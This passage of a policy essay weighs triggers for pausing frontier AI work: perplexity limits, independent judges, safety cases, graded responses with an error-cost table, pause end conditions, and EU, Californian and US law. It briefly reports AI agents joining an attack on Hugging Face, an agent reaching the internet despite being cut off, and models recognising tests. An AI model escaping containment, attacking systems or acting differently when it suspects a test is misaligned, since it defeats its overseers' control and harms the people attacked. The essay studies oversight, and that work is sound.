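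The most serious weakness of a perplexity limit seems to be that it barely detects improvements from later training. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's perplexity scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models became far more capable. A company close to the limit could also stop pretraining early and put the computing power into later stages.

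The comparison problem looks easier to solve. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data and reported 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison was possible because both companies divide text into tokens the same way and OpenAI shared its test set. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, suggested measuring bits per byte in future, so that companies that divide text differently could also compare results.

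Sol's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and a perplexity limit below about 0.8 wouldn't have prevented that. Perplexity is better suited to deciding when developers must start rigorous testing, or to capping the whole field while they work on monitoring, than to catching a particular dangerous model. A trigger meant to catch one still needs capability tests and records of what agents have done.

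### Who judges

Whoever decides whether a trigger has been met should work for an employer that doesn't lose money if it has. Karnofsky's account of the pressure he felt to find models harmless is a good reason for this. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (April 2026), the leading companies make the final decision on their own models and have no duty to listen to outside testers. There is often little independence inside the companies either. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies zero for involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described in detail anything like an executive responsible for risk.

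That someone could be a government agency. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed mandatory testing by qualified outsiders and an agency that could block or withdraw models that pose unacceptable risk, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Amodei compared this to aircraft inspection. The rules would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

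Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think that judging models case by case is bound to fail, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will be. They fear that companies would carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval" (quoted in Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*). They are probably right about biology, where two of the most careful developers couldn't determine how dangerous their own models were. The objection is much weaker when the condition is a plain fact. For example, an outside evaluator doesn't need a theory of AI risk to establish that an agent reached the internet when it was supposed to be cut off.

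### Who has to prove what

When a trigger refers to potential danger, the developer bears the burden of proof, which it usually tries to meet with a safety case. Most safety cases for advanced AI rest on one of three kinds of argument, as Stelling and colleagues describe them. An *inability* argument is that the model can't do the dangerous thing. A *control* argument is that barriers and monitoring would prevent harm even if the model tried. An *alignment* argument is that the model is unlikely to try.

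In May, Heron's developer could no longer use its inability argument, so it needed a control argument. Control arguments can fail suddenly, as OpenAI's did in September 2026 when an agent reached the internet. An alignment argument is even harder to make when a model often identifies its situation as a possible test. So the developer's case gets harder to make as models improve, even if the standard of proof stays the same.

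The standard has to be one that a developer could still meet, such as showing that the chance of a stated harm is below a stated level. People could then argue about the level before they know whose model it will stop. Bengio and colleagues report that, unlike in aviation or nuclear power, company frameworks typically contain no explicit numerical limits on risk.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with European and Californian law. The framework requires the company to write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might no longer hold.

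That requirement could be a good way to write triggers. A safety case depends on assumptions, and the failure of any important one can be a condition for stopping. If the case assumes that agents can't reach the internet, work stops when one does. The company chose the assumption, so it can hardly call the trigger arbitrary, and nobody has to settle how dangerous the model is before acting. OpenAI's September halt worked much like this. But a company can rewrite the case with a more convenient assumption, so someone outside the company should hold a copy.

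### Matching the response to the evidence

Much of the dispute over early and late triggers assumes that the response is a full halt. If a trigger can also set off cheaper responses, people who disagree about a halt may agree about the rest. The evidence could call for responses like these:

| Evidence | Cheap response | Moderate response | Costly response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential danger | Monitor all of the model's work, run harder tests and tell the government | Halt the riskiest internal uses and limit release to a few vetted testers | Halt training, if the harm would be irreversible and no safeguard covers it |
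| Confirmed capability | Warn the people who will have to defend against it | Release only with a safety case that outsiders have checked | Halt release and further training until there is such a case |
| Confirmed harm | Report the incident and preserve the records | Withdraw the functions involved and admit outside investigators | Halt all similar work until investigators know the cause |

Nearly everyone in the dispute could accept the least burdensome responses, such as incident reports. Narayanan and Kapoor support these, and people who want an early trigger would accept them but want much more. The sharpest disagreement is about halting training over possible danger.

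The error-cost formula shows how the cheaper options narrow the gap. Suppose that missing a danger would cost 1,000 units, and a developer can choose among the following:

| Response | Cost if the model is safe | Share of the danger it removes | Best choice when the probability of danger is |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | below 0.3% |
| Cheap | 1 | 30% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| Moderate | 10 | 60% | 2.9% to 23% |
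| Costly | 100 | 90% | above 23% |

If the only options were to halt or do nothing, the developer should halt whenever the probability of danger was above 10%. Someone who put it at 4% would then oppose the halt, and someone who put it at 20% would support it. With all four options, both should choose the moderate response. The halt is then worthwhile only above 23%, because the danger it removes beyond what the moderate response removes must be worth the extra 90 units.

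Less drastic options don't remove the disagreement about values. If a missed danger does 10,000 units of harm instead of 1,000, the halt becomes the best choice when the probability of danger is above 2.9%, and both people should want it. The figures also depend on the moderate response removing 60% of the danger. Refusals and classifiers may come close to that for a model that might help someone make a weapon, but they may not for an agent that can find its way through barriers.

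A company may also always find the moderate response sufficient. OpenAI made plans to sell Astra when it confirmed that the model was at the highest level in its framework. A graded trigger therefore needs a rule for tightening the response as well as relaxing it. OpenAI's 30-minute deadline for security alerts is a small-scale example, and a trigger for a whole model could work the same way over weeks. If a developer had restricted a model and still couldn't say after 30 days whether it was dangerous, the developer would have to stop training or persuade an outside judge that the restrictions were enough.

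### What ends a pause

A pause that ends on a date may end before anything is safer, while one that ends on a condition may never end.

Pachocki's limit would end when a condition is met. His example of a monitoring milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI also made monitoring the first test in its 30 November proposal. Monitoring is a sensible choice because developers need it to detect almost every kind of misbehavior.

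Nobody knows how long it would take to reach such a milestone. Pachocki thinks AI may bring many advances in pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027, and doubts that work on monitoring will keep up. If he is right, companies could reach the limit quickly and wait there for a long time, and they would have a strong motive to declare that they had met the condition. The standard would therefore have to specify the test that a new monitor must pass, such as catching a set share of deliberately planted misbehavior, and someone other than the developers would have to run it.

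OpenAI also proposed, as a principle, limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. These limits have no obvious end point, but they could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. They would apply even to a perfectly aligned system, since OpenAI thinks people might still be unable to control something far beyond their understanding.

Anthropic's six-week delay of its next training run has a date and a condition, which is better than a date alone. The company will wait beyond January if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security work by then, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical account by a software developer, objects that no outsider saw the original date and that Anthropic alone decides when it is satisfied.

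The same critic doubts the 14-day wait before a new model may help build its successors. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety work. For instance, research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could also make it a better product.

Outsiders can check some claims about a pause. Anthropic mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, and because a false statement there carries legal risk, the critic accepts that something was probably postponed. Embedded evaluators could check much more, such as which models researchers used in the 14 days and what for. A pause is easier to believe if the company tells an evaluator in advance when work was due to start and what must happen first.

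### What the law requires

None of the main AI safety laws in force or awaiting enforcement in late 2026 plainly requires a developer to stop as soon as danger can't be ruled out. The European Union's rules come closest.

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. They can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice. METR quotes the Code as requiring signatories to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Signatories also commit to proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. A developer that can't determine whether the risks are acceptable must therefore reduce them before proceeding.

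On paper, that is a trigger at potential danger, but in practice the developer defines "acceptable" and decides whether the standard is met. The developer can also decline to sign and comply with the Act in some other way. OpenAI reads its duties as covering models it has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally. The research models behind the Hugging Face break-in were never intended for release, so it is unclear how much the rules would have applied to them. The European Commission can demand that a company restrict a model on the EU market or withdraw it, but officials decide this after examining the case, and a test result doesn't automatically lead to it.

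California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that includes their thresholds for catastrophic risk. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its framework. It can therefore punish a company for ignoring a pause only if the company's framework promised one.

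This gives companies a reason to be vague. A developer that writes "we will halt training if an agent escapes" could be fined for carrying on after an escape, but not if it had written only "we may consider halting". The fine is also small. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest to which some of these duties apply, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue.

Zhu adds that neither the EU nor California requires a company to list each commitment it has changed. Anthropic's framework for complying with these laws does itemize its changes, but the company has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so nobody can check the list against them. Publishing both the list and the earlier versions would take little work, and requiring it would make it much harder for a company to weaken a commitment unnoticed.

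New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, created an Office of AI Transparency, according to Reason's *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI* (2026). The Decoder groups the act with SB 53 and an Illinois bill as transparency measures. All three help outsiders learn what a company has promised and what has gone wrong, but they leave the decision to pause with the company.

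President Trump's executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before wider release. AI Central's *Free to Build* notes that this is voluntary and puts no binding limits on development. A draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would create binding duties for large developers. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the bill would also block, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. States could still regulate what happens once a model is in use, but they probably couldn't require a halt in training.

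### Amodei's five principles

The law that Amodei outlined on 30 November would go a good deal further. Common Dreams summarizes its five parts:

- **Risk assessment:** companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally.
- **Testing and auditing:** independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- **Embedded evaluators:** outsiders would work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
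- **A speed limit:** companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors.
- **Pacing:** companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

The speed limit applies whether or not anyone has found a danger, so there is no test result to dispute. The pacing rule puts the burden of proof on the developer and would be an early trigger, depending on how strict the thresholds were. Amodei, as quoted by Mowshowitz, would also let states pass stronger rules in most areas and keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A company that had passed every test could therefore still be liable if it ignored a warning and caused harm.

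Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks the waiting periods are too short and that the plan would let companies get dangerously close to fully automated self-improvement. A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go further than a slowdown by permanently banning superintelligence and pausing advanced development until Congress has passed comprehensive rules. The trigger for resuming development would then be a law instead of a safety case.

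Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, likes many of the proposals in Amodei's essay but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He points out that the only federal bill the company's lobbyists had promoted was a draft from October that would have let the government block a model only when it posed an imminent catastrophic harm. That trigger comes much later than the one in the essay, and it would put the burden of proof on the government. Amodei writes that Anthropic hopes "to formalize over time" the steps it has taken. Bullock suggests that somebody write the strong bill the essay describes, and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports the bill.
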